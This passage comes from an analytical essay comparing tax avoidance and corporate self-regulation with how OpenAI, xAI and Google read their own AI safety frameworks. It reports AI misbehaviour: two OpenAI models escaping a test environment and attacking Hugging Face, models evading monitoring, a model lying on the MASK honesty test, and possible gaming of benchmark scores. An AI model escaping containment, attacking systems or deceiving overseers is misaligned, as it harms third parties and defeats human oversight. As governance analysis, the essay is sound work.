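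Even *Gregory* is open to this objection. Layser (2023), in *Weekly SSRN Tax Article Review and Roundup*, describes David Elkins's argument that the courts examined the wrong provision. The reorganization rules let Gregory separate the Monitor shares from her company's other assets. Her tax saving came from other rules, which taxed the proceeds of winding up a company more lightly than dividends. If her company had owned only Monitor shares, she could have wound it up without objection. Layser replies that the transaction as a whole was still arguably abusive.

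Politics may also have influenced the result. Likhovski (2004), in *The Duke and the Lady*, argues that Hand's decision owed much to its timing, because scandals about tax avoidance by rich industrialists and bankers had dominated the preceding weeks. But the main evidence Hand cited for the statute's purpose predated the scandals. Congressional committees had written in 1924 that the exemption was there so that "ordinary business transactions will not be prevented". Politics might still explain why Hand gave that statement so much weight.

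A critic can also ask whether the conduct defeats every purpose the lawmakers stated, which removes the need to choose between those purposes. If the conduct serves one purpose at the expense of another, the accusation of avoidance is much weaker.

### Five questions

The cases and the research suggest five questions to ask about a convenient reading of a rule:

1. What purpose did the rule's makers state when they made it? Hand used the committee reports in this way. They predated Gregory's scheme by four years, so nobody could have written them with her in mind.
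2. Would the step make sense if the rule did not exist? In the Supreme Court's opinion in *Gregory*, Justice George Sutherland asked what she had done "apart from the tax motive" and found no business reason for it. In the Times Higher Education's *Huddersfield loses £600,000 'tax avoidance' case*, a British tribunal similarly found that a university had set up a leasing scheme only to claim VAT. An earlier tribunal had supported the university, so this question does not always have an obvious answer.
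3. Did the firm announce its reading before it needed it? McBarnet found that accountants often asked the Inland Revenue for informal advice about transactions that they described as hypothetical or did not attach to a named client. A firm that gives its name and asks openly takes a greater risk, because officials may refuse and will know whom to watch. A private record shows less, since tax advisers learned to write business purposes into company minutes.
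4. Does the firm apply the same reading when it is costly? McBarnet's accounting cases suggest this question. The directors of Argyll relied on substance when they wanted to include another company in their accounts, while others relied on legal form when they wanted to leave one out. These were different companies, but a single firm that switched between the two arguments would be choosing its reading to suit the result. The Duke does better here, because his reading bound him to keep paying a gardener who left.
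5. Would the rule still do any work if everyone read it this way? Sutherland objected that Gregory's reading would "deprive the statutory provision in question of all serious purpose". The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it refused to let the exception for defeat devices apply more often than the ban.

Buell (*Good Faith and Law Evasion*, 2011) argues that the law can best identify evasive people by examining their state of mind, as it already does in some doctrines of good faith. Timing and consistency are useful evidence of state of mind because they do not depend on what a firm says about its motives. But good faith does not make a reading correct, and a contrived reading can still win in court.

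### The boilers

The institutions that sold their boilers to avoid VAT relied on a difference between two kinds of untaxed sale. Education is *exempt* from VAT, so a university cannot reclaim the VAT on what it buys to provide it, as a minister later explained in Hansard. Water was *zero-rated*, meaning taxable at 0%, so a company that sold it could reclaim VAT on its costs. At the 8% rate that applied to domestic fuel from April 1994, a residence that bought £100,000 of fuel paid £8,000 in VAT that it could not recover but that the company taking over the boilers could.

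The government had stated two purposes for the tax. In the March 1993 Budget speech (Hansard, 1993), the chancellor, Norman Lamont, said that taxing domestic fuel would encourage energy efficiency in every household and raise considerable revenue. Eight days later the prime minister gave the same two reasons in *Mr Major's Comments on the VAT Increase on Fuel* (Major, 1993). Parliament did not fully share these aims, and in December 1994 the House of Commons refused to let the rate rise from 8% to 17.5% as planned.

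The scheme defeated both purposes, because the Treasury lost the revenue and the residence had no new reason to save fuel. Insulating the roof would also have lowered the residence's VAT, but by saving fuel, as the tax was meant to encourage.

Without the tax, selling the boilers would have made little sense. The residence got the same hot water but now had a company to run and lawyers to pay. The answer would be different if an independent contractor had bought the boilers, replaced old ones and borne the cost of breakdowns, since some organizations outsource their heating for those reasons.

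Dates help separate these cases. An institution that was buying its heat from a contractor before the 1993 Budget was not responding to the new tax. One that sold its boilers between the announcement and April 1994 has more to explain, unless it asked the VAT authority about the arrangement first.

The scheme also does badly on consistency. In Hansard (1996), the Treasury minister Phillip Oppenheim said that universities and hospitals received funding on the assumption that they paid VAT on fuel. An institution that used the scheme therefore treated its heating as a purchase of water when accounting for VAT, while keeping public money meant to cover the tax on that heating. Oppenheim was defending a measure against the scheme, so his account deserves some caution, but budget documents from the time could confirm it.

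The institutions' best defence is that the rule would still have had an effect. Most households could not easily set up a company to own their boiler, so they would have kept paying the tax. Oppenheim estimated that the scheme could have cost about £170 million across all sectors if nobody had stopped it, while Lamont had expected the tax on domestic fuel to raise £950 million in its first year. The tax would have survived, but organizations that could afford the advice could have avoided it.

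The evidence points strongly to avoidance, though not necessarily to illegality. The government closed the scheme by changing the wording of the law: HM Treasury's *The Value Added Tax (Anti-avoidance (Heating)) Order 1996* (1996) ended the zero rate for heated water from 27 June 1996. McBarnet's 2001 account, in which water carries no VAT, therefore describes a gap that had already closed.

### When the author is also the subject

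A company that writes its own rule cannot say that it did not know what the rule's writers wanted, though a university can plausibly say this about hundreds of legislators. The company's managers may have compromised, and Katz's argument applies to one person weighing several considerations as well as to a legislature. But the company chose the words and usually explained them when it published them, so that explanation is better evidence of the rule's purpose than a minister's speech is of Parliament's.

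Its later explanations deserve less trust, because it benefits from a convenient reading and may be the first to decide whether that reading is right. Lord Atkin, who dissented in the Duke of Westminster's case, faced a similar difficulty with the letter that the Duke's own solicitors had written to Allman. The Duke said that it merely recorded Allman's satisfaction with the deed. Atkin asked why anyone would have needed such a record:

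- Allman had already accepted the deed by signing it.
- The solicitors had signed the letter across a sixpenny stamp, as they would a contract.
- Without a further agreement, Allman and the others could have claimed their full wages on top of the new payments, which would have cost the Duke several thousand pounds a year.

Atkin concluded that Allman had agreed to take the 38 shillings as part of his wages. Most of his colleagues found no such agreement, and two of them read the letter as expressing only a hope or expectation about what Allman would claim. Atkin was right to test the Duke's later explanation against what the Duke's advisers had done at the time. But he failed to persuade the others, which shows that a well-advised author can produce documents that support more than one reading.

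For an AI developer's safety framework, the equivalent documents are the original text, the announcement that accompanied it and the reasons given for each amendment. A developer can also easily announce how it reads its own framework, whereas a taxpayer had to ask an official who might say no. So if a developer waits until it wants to release a model to explain what "halt" or "adequate" means, the delay is more suspicious than a taxpayer's would be.

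To check whether the rule still constrains the developer, outsiders don't have to rely on the developer's account of what the rule meant. They can ask the developer to describe a model that would trigger the safeguard under its reading. If it can't describe any such model, however dangerous, its reading means the developer will never have to apply the safeguard.

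## What changes when the firm writes the rules itself?

Two decades before he argued for binding principles in tax law, John Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that companies should write many of their own regulations and that the state should punish them for breaches. His research on corporate crime, which included interviews with more than 200 senior executives, had convinced him that governments could never afford enough inspectors. His scheme, enforced self-regulation, has five parts:

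1. The law compels each company to write rules for its own business, within minimum standards set by the legislature.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after hearing from citizens' groups and other interested parties.
3. The company sets up its own inspection group, and the regulator audits the group's independence and toughness.
4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator. A director who fails to do so commits a crime.
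5. Breaking an approved rule is an offense.

Braithwaite thought company inspectors would find more than government inspectors did. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

He also expected self-written rules to be harder to avoid. A general rule has to fit every firm, so it becomes vague or complicated in ways that company lawyers exploit. A rule for one firm can be short and exact. For example, each company would replace the duty to give a "true and fair" view with its own accounting rules, and courts could convict it for departing from them.

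Managers might also respect a rule more if they had written it. From 1977, American mine operators could ask to replace a federal safety standard with an equally safe method of their own, and the government granted about 600 requests. Officials told Braithwaite they rarely had to cite a company for breaking one of these rules. They thought this was because companies were committed to rules they had asked for, but nobody had tested that explanation.

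### Did Braithwaite foresee the problem?

Braithwaite discusses nine objections to letting companies write their own rules. One is that they would write rules that helped them "evade the spirit of the law". They might write no rules at all, or slip in provisions whose effect the regulator did not notice. Company lawyers would certainly spend longer on the text than any official could. Braithwaite admits there is "no satisfactory answer" to this. He suspects that simple rules written by companies would be no easier to evade than complex ones written by governments, but says only evidence could settle the question.

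He also concedes that approving thousands of sets of rules might cost more than it saved. For some hazards, such as coal dust, he wants a single national limit because local deals between companies and officials would be too dangerous. He admits, too, that no one could fully guarantee that the inspection group would be independent, since managers who could not cut its budget could still refuse its travel requests or give it bad offices.

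Much of his answer depends on the regulator approving the rules, because otherwise a company can write a rule that it already meets. Approved rules may still be poor. A coal mining official told him that weak safety plans could explain the last four major mining disasters in the United States.

No agency has to approve the frameworks that SB 53 makes binding. Braithwaite describes a close precedent under the Clean Water Act. Companies that handled oil had to write spill-prevention plans and faced penalties of $5,000 a day for departing from them. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only if there was a spill, but the company had to follow the agency's guidelines, and a professional engineer had to certify that the plan reflected good practice.

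### When a policy counts as compliance

Braithwaite wanted regulators to check whether a company's inspection group worked. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied what happens when courts accept such arrangements without checking. She calls the process *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the organizations a law regulates help determine what it means.

American employment law is her main example. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but did not tell employers what procedures to adopt. *Legal Rational Myths* (1996) attributes this kind of vagueness largely to corporate lobbying. Employers responded by creating antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. As these spread, managers and lawyers began to treat having them as compliance. Eventually judges did too, and an employer could offer its grievance procedure as evidence that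 it had not discriminated.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring to a policy or procedure if the judge used it as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. Deference became more common over the period. In the district courts, where cases begin, it occurred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the circuit courts, which hear appeals, it rose from 0% of opinions before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

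*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to measure how deference was related to the result. For each policy or procedure that a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower, so an employee with an otherwise even chance would have had about one chance in four. The reduction was almost as large as when a judge examined a procedure and found it adequate, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many procedures as they examined and approved.

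A 2000 ruling shows how little a policy might need to do. An employee said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's complaint procedure required her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor first and did not protect people who complained from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

Judges could do better when they looked at how a policy operated. In a 1986 case, a power company said it had refused to promote a woman because its policy against nepotism ruled out employees' spouses. The court ruled for her, finding that the company had often ignored the policy for men whose wives worked there and that promoting her would not have broken its terms.

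Krieger and colleagues cannot tell from written opinions whether the policies persuaded the judges or helped them justify decisions they had already made. They doubt that judges deliberately used the policies as justification, because the association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. It also held in rulings on whether to dismiss a case before trial, when judges must not draw inferences in the employer's favor. The reason for the association matters less to a company deciding what to put in writing than the rulings themselves.

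Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when employees had little power and when the judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motives. A court reviewing an AI developer's safeguards might face a similar difficulty. It would have to rely mostly on the developer's own tests and documents to judge a risk that might never have caused harm.

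### Programs that look effective

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Kimberly Krawiec argues that much of American law has the same weakness. Courts and agencies often reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance program, but the signs of an effective program are "easily mimicked". A company can adopt a code of conduct, training and a complaints line without stopping the misconduct they are supposed to prevent.

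Krawiec found only three large studies of the compliance programs that federal sentencing guidelines recommend. None found that the programs deterred lawbreaking. In one, companies with more of the recommended features had more willful and repeated breaches of workplace safety law. The researchers suspected that the programs were window-dressing. But settlements often require companies to adopt these programs, so some companies may have had them because of their violations.

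Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations, but sincere and insincere companies can have the same paperwork. Laws also leave gaps that someone has to fill in practice, and the companies and their advisers have the most to gain from how those gaps are filled. *Constructing the Content and Meaning of Law and Compliance* (2021) adds that these advisers gain more influence as rules become more complex and ambiguous.

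Technology companies' privacy programs have produced a similar dispute. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers and described influential executives who were building privacy into their companies' products. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, interviewed engineers and others who designed the products, and reported in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) that they understood privacy narrowly and that it barely affected their designs. He later applied Edelman's theory to privacy law, arguing that companies were substituting symbols of compliance for real protection. Both sets of interviews could be accurate, because privacy officers know the program and engineers know what went into the product. To find out whether a safety framework changes anything, a researcher would likewise need to talk to the people who train and release the models.

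### Author, subject and first judge

In the tax cases, different people held most of the roles that an AI developer combines:

| Role | Tax | AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Parliament | The developer |
| Following it | The taxpayer | The developer |
| Judging first whether the facts meet it | The taxpayer, whom the tax authority can challenge | The developer |
| Settling a dispute | A court | The developer, unless the law gives an outsider this power |
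| Amending the rule | Parliament | The developer |

If a developer can amend its framework with only a board meeting and some criticism, it doesn't need an artificial arrangement or a strained reading to get around a rule. A record of never breaking the letter of the framework is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless the text has stayed the same.

Creative compliance becomes useful again when a law requires a developer to follow its own framework. The developer can amend the framework to permit its next release, but the amendment cannot make an earlier breach lawful. To defend what it has already done, the developer has to argue, as a taxpayer would, that its conduct fit the wording in force at the time.

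A company can be penalized for breaking rules it wrote itself, as Chrysler was in the 1970s. To sell cars in the United States, Chrysler needed a certificate based on specifications it had submitted for anything likely to affect emissions. It then built cars that didn't match some of those specifications. Chrysler argued that the cars still met the federal emission limits, but an appeals court upheld the penalties. Braithwaite explains that the court was protecting the principle that a company must follow its own approved terms even if breaking them does no harm. This principle makes self-written rules enforceable, but it also penalizes a company for including more detail than it had to.

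### Six predictions

If AI developers treat their own rules the way the firms McBarnet studied treated the law, their frameworks and conduct should show some of the following patterns. A hypothetical framework might, for example, require a developer to withhold any model that scores 50% or more on a test of hacking ability.

1. Developers will use discretionary wording for the triggers. The framework may give exact dates for publishing reports but require a halt only when safeguards are not "adequate". Vague wording suits a company that interprets its own rule, but it may also be honest, since dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. The prediction would fail if outsiders could apply the triggers and reach the same answers as the developer, or if developers made the triggers more exact as their models approached them.

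2. Where a framework contains a number, results will tend to fall just on the permitted side, as solar farms did at 49.9 MW. A developer can often turn 51% into 48% by changing the version of the test or trying less hard to bring out the model's abilities. Scores spread evenly around the limit would count against this, as would a developer that treated 48% as if it were 50%. Since each company releases few models, a change of test after a high score may be easier to detect than a cluster of results.

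3. Developers will class products outside the category that the framework covers. If it applies only to "new models", a developer may call a much more capable system an update, much as Chrysler got a family car classed as a light truck. The evidence against this would be developers applying the framework to borderline products when the text gave them a way out.

4. Developers will settle doubtful wording in their own favor after the need arises. Nobody will have explained what "withhold" means until the company wants to give the model to selected customers, and then it will turn out to allow that. Interpretations published well before a release would count against the prediction, and so would a reasonable share of doubtful questions decided at the developer's expense. One or two favorable readings prove little, because some of them will be correct.

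5. A legally binding text will be thinner than a voluntary one. American drug companies argued along these lines in the 1970s, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to read reports from laboratories' internal quality units. The industry said that the units would stop being frank with managers, and the FDA agreed not to request the reports routinely. A binding framework that repeated every voluntary commitment, at the same level of detail, would count against this prediction. If the binding text is shorter, it also matters whether the company goes on keeping the promises it left out.

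6. Developers will amend commitments rather than break them. If a model scores 55%, the limit will rise to 60% before the release. The timing alone would not prove avoidance, because people often discover a rule's faults when they first have to use it. Stronger evidence against the prediction would be a developer that accepted the delay and changed the limit only afterward, or that tightened its rules as often as it loosened them when a release was near.

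These patterns can replace one another. A developer with discretionary triggers has less need to reinterpret or amend them, and one that can amend its framework freely has less need to keep scores below a limit. The absence of one pattern may therefore mean only that the developer had an easier option. This is a weakness of the theory, because its predictions are harder to disprove as a group than individually. A fair test would look for commitments that became burdensome and treat each one the developer kept without weakening as evidence against the whole theory.

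### Why developers might do more than they promised

Braithwaite's own research gives reasons to expect this. In some American drug companies, the head of quality control decided whether each batch of a drug was fit to sell, and only the president could overrule that decision, in writing. Presidents had little reason to do so, since a single batch was unimportant to them and they would be personally responsible if it injured customers. To show employees that specifications mattered, one quality control director had rejected a batch that was slightly too strong, although the FDA would probably not have noticed the excess.

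Reputation can have a similar effect. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays. It recalled 1.2 million bottles and praised the employee who had discovered the problem. SmithKline's executives, who gave this account, also complained that the FDA's press release made it seem that the agency had forced the recall. A company has less reason to go beyond the rules if it expects no credit for doing so.

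AI developers may also worry about how their staff will react. Researchers who think a release breaks the company's promises can object, resign or speak publicly, and SB 53 protects those who report a breach. Some managers who write a framework may fear the risks it describes, and so might stop a release that the wording allowed. Braithwaite thought an inspection group with a duty to report to the regulator could push managers further than the rules were meant to.

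Observers may be able to tell these motives apart by where the extra effort appears. A developer that cares mainly about its reputation would probably put more effort where customers, journalists and governments can see it. Pressure from staff would probably also affect systems that the company uses only internally. Real concern about risk would probably sometimes lead a company to accept a delay that neither the text nor public opinion required.

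New committees and published policies are therefore poor evidence for the optimistic view, since Edelman and Krawiec would expect them too. A costly decision that the company did not advertise would be much better evidence. Outsiders will seldom hear of such decisions, or of quiet breaches, unless an employee, a regulator or a court case reveals them.

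## Have AI developers read their own frameworks narrowly?

Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 are each about the meaning of a few words in a developer's own framework. In each, a company released a model, critics said the framework required it to do more, and the company disagreed. OpenAI's case is the best documented, because both the framework and the company's explanation are public. For xAI and Google, the main account is Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

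The Midas Project also made the main allegation against OpenAI. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the group had accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI says it is confident it complies. The Midas Project searches for broken promises and has little reason to count the kept ones, so these disputes can show that developers sometimes read their frameworks narrowly, but not how often they do so.

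### OpenAI and long-range autonomy

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and running code and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out each risk in a table, with separate columns for the capability, the harm it could lead to and the safeguards required. For High cybersecurity, the required safeguards include protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment".

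OpenAI was already using the model internally, with weaker protection than that. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a system that checked employees' use of the model after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that such checks would not prevent harm well enough for a formal report on internal safeguards.

In a note in the same section, OpenAI explained why it thought it could go ahead. The company had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a complete cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

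The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column on harm, which describes two dangers. Attackers could launch many more cyberattacks, and a model that also had long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's own monitoring and containment. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy. The dispute is about whether a condition attached to the harm also applies to the safeguard.

The Midas Project argued that it does not, and that OpenAI had therefore broken its framework and SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's reply that substitute tests and expert judgment, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the writer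 Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

There is good evidence that the ambiguity was real. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but that long-range autonomy might be the crucial capability and the framework was unclear. The critique called OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, so it was not written to excuse the company, and it appeared before anyone had found a use for the ambiguity.

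Two other parts of the framework favor the critics, though. In a separate table on long-range autonomy, OpenAI suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has both long-range autonomy and a High capability of any kind. On OpenAI's reading, the entry for cybersecurity adds little to this. An appendix also lists lack of autonomy as one of the claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. So the framework already let OpenAI excuse a model that could not act alone, but only if OpenAI showed that it couldn't.

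That would have been difficult, because OpenAI said it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. Its other evidence was mixed. The company thought the model's performance in simulated hacking suggested improved autonomy over long tasks, and testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But the security firm Irregular found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in its multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI may well have been right about the model, but under its reading of the framework it did not have to prove that.

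The five questions for telling avoidance from an honest reading give a mixed result:

1. *Purpose.* The misalignment safeguards mainly answer the danger that a capable model will escape OpenAI's controls, and the framework itself ties that danger to autonomy. This supports OpenAI.
2. *Artificial steps.* OpenAI would have used the model internally if the framework had never existed. It did not rearrange anything to fit the wording, so this question counts neither for nor against it.
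3. *Timing.* The framework had been public for almost ten months. OpenAI explained this part of it only when it released a model that the other reading would have caught.
4. *Consistency.* OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. It treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had used the same standard of proof for both, it would have needed the safeguards or a much better test.
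5. *Remaining effect.* The safeguards would still apply to a model with both capabilities, and it is easy to describe one. But while OpenAI has no robust test, it can decide for itself when a model has become autonomous enough.

The reading was plausible, but OpenAI announced it late and gave itself an easier standard of proof. It could have avoided most of the suspicion by publishing the clarification a few months earlier.

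OpenAI seems to have had a model with both capabilities by July, when two of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face over several days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, recalled OpenAI's argument from February and asked, "so where are the safeguards now". In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal use of its leading models and on its most advanced training, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It has since extended the monitoring. Even on its own reading of its framework, OpenAI probably should have had stronger safeguards by July, unless it argues that a test is not a "deployment".

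No public ruling has settled the February dispute. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 15 November (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But the case centers on the attack on Hugging Face and rests on unfair competition and nuisance law, so a court could decide it without interpreting "in conjunction with".

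### xAI and the 50% limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a rule that outsiders could apply much more easily. MASK is a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to say things that contradict its own stated beliefs. According to Gallagher, the framework that xAI published in August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's justification was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply.

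This argument is stronger than it may sound, because a programmer who wants a function rewritten is not asking the model for its beliefs, and MASK may be a poor guide to how the model behaves at work. But xAI's reading fits the purpose of the limit poorly. Gallagher argues that the limit was there because of the risk of losing control of a model, and that this risk is probably greater with a model that acts on a computer than with one that only talks. A coding model can also lie about its work, for example by reporting that a program has passed its tests when it has not.

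The timing also counts against the view that coding models are exempt. A company that publishes a framework one week and a model the next must have been preparing both at once, so if xAI thought coding models should be exempt, it could have said so in the framework. Whether xAI applies the exemption consistently is harder to judge from one coding model. If another coding model scored 40% and xAI also declined to count that as a pass, that would be evidence of consistency.

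The answers to the remaining two questions slightly favor xAI. Companies build coding models because customers want them, so the product was not an artificial device, unlike the company Evelyn Gregory set up for a few days. The limit would also still apply to general chat models. But coding agents are among the most capable systems AI companies sell, so the exemption would make the limit much less effective, and increasingly so.

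xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" and describes it as just below the threshold. It must be a rate of lying if that comparison is right, because xAI's limit was on lying. A model that was honest 49% of the time might have lied in the other 51% of cases and failed, or it might have avoided answering in many of them and passed easily.

If 49% is the rate of lying, the model barely met the limit. A benchmark is a sample of possible questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model whose true rate was 50% would usually score between about 47% and 53%, so a score of 49% isn't enough to conclude that the model lies less than half the time. To be confident of that, a developer would need a score of around 47% or less.

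The score also cannot show that xAI aimed for the limit. By the previous section's second prediction, developers' results should tend to fall just on the permitted side of any number in a framework, and 49% is exactly what it would lead one to expect. But there are several ways to get there:

- The score may have landed there by chance.
- xAI may have trained the model to lie less until it passed, and then stopped. This would resemble the boiler owner who accepts a limit on operating hours, since the model really would lie less.
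- xAI may have trained it on questions very like those in the test, so that it improved on MASK and nowhere else.
- xAI may have tried several versions of the model or the test and reported a favorable one.

The 174 solar farms of 49.9 MW were convincing evidence because there were so many of them and none were just above the limit. To judge a single model, outsiders would need other evidence, such as earlier versions' scores or results from a different honesty test. The prediction about scores near a limit is still untested, and few developers publish a numerical limit that would allow a test.

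### Google and the updated Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

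The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and found no reason to hold the update back. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the update, with a separate model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

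Google's second answer may be a complete defense to the narrowest version of the charge. The promise, as Gallagher quotes it, is to evaluate, and a company can evaluate a model without publishing the results. In that case Google kept its promise, though for a week the public had to take this on trust. The first answer is harder to defend, because the quoted promise depends on how much performance has increased and makes no exception for a new mode of an old model. It is hard to see how a rise in score from 31.1% to 84.6% could not be a material increase.

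The comparison exaggerates the effect of the update, because Gemini 3 Pro did not have Deep Think's extra time to reason. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. Skill at abstract puzzles is also not dangerous in itself. But a rule like this is meant to make the developer check whether dangerous abilities have improved too, and a large jump in general reasoning is a good reason to check.

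Google gave its explanation only after someone asked for it, which counts against it. Whether Google was consistent depends on Gallagher's inference that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it was, Google relied on the old model's evaluations for one product and published a new model card for the other, seven days apart. If it was not, there may be no inconsistency. There is no sign of an artificial step, since a company would want to release a better reasoning mode anyway. Under Google's reading, the rule would still cover new models, but Google could greatly improve an existing model through a new mode without triggering it.

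The xAI and Google cases both give some support to the prediction that developers will classify products as outside their frameworks. The xAI case is clearer because the company reportedly said that the limit did not apply, whereas Google says it tested the system anyway. Neither case involved a product as plainly mislabeled as Chrysler's family car.

The prediction may also depend on how a company defines what its framework covers. OpenAI applies its framework to incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and to significant new features that make an existing safety report "no longer reasonably applicable". This wording would make Google's first answer harder to give. But if it is unclear whether a model is covered, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision, and the company's leadership appoints that group's members.

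### How much the wording leaves open

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with how older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, manage risk. It scored each framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores against the standards of the nuclear industry are not surprising in a field this young. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median, so other companies had already shown that much of what was missing could be done.

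The gap was smallest in risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds for action. The best practices combined would score only 39% there, compared with 75% for governance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. For important decisions such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

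The study scored what companies wrote, and a careful company can have a vague framework. The scoring also involved judgment, and it measured whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. But Anthropic, which scored highest, has since drawn a similar criticism. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

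The attack on Hugging Face gave outsiders an unusual chance to check a framework's trigger against a real event. OpenAI's framework requires a halt if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, and several experts told Nolan that the models involved seemed to have reached it. Johnston agreed that this was the plain reading, but pointed out that one route to Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models had met the standard. A trigger will rarely bind a company against its will if the company's critics cannot be sure that it applies after a model has broken into another company.

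The prediction about discretionary triggers has the strongest support of those about how developers would write and read their rules. Much of the vagueness may be honest, since nobody knows exactly which test score makes a model dangerous. xAI's numerical limit was an exception, and it shows the risk of being precise, because outsiders could tell that a model had exceeded the limit by comparing two figures.

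### Safeguards without proof

Developers have also given up readings that would have suited them. OpenAI did so in the same document that contains its disputed note. To judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, OpenAI used three sets of tests:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking competitions | About the same | About the same |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
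| Attacks on simulated networks, share of scenarios solved | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI could have argued that the model was still not High, since it regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model had failed all of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. It applied the High safeguards against misuse anyway because it could not rule that level out. It sent some risky requests to a less capable model and required heavy users of the more dangerous features to verify their identity, both of which inconvenience paying customers.

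Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It said it had not established that the model needed them but, unlike with earlier models, could not rule out the need through testing.

Neither decision fits the view that developers always take the narrowest reading available. When it is unclear whether a client owes a tax, a tax adviser does not usually recommend paying it to be safe. The companies did benefit, since a precautionary announcement is good publicity and avoids an argument about whether the threshold has been crossed. But they would probably have won that argument, because outsiders could not run most of the tests themselves.

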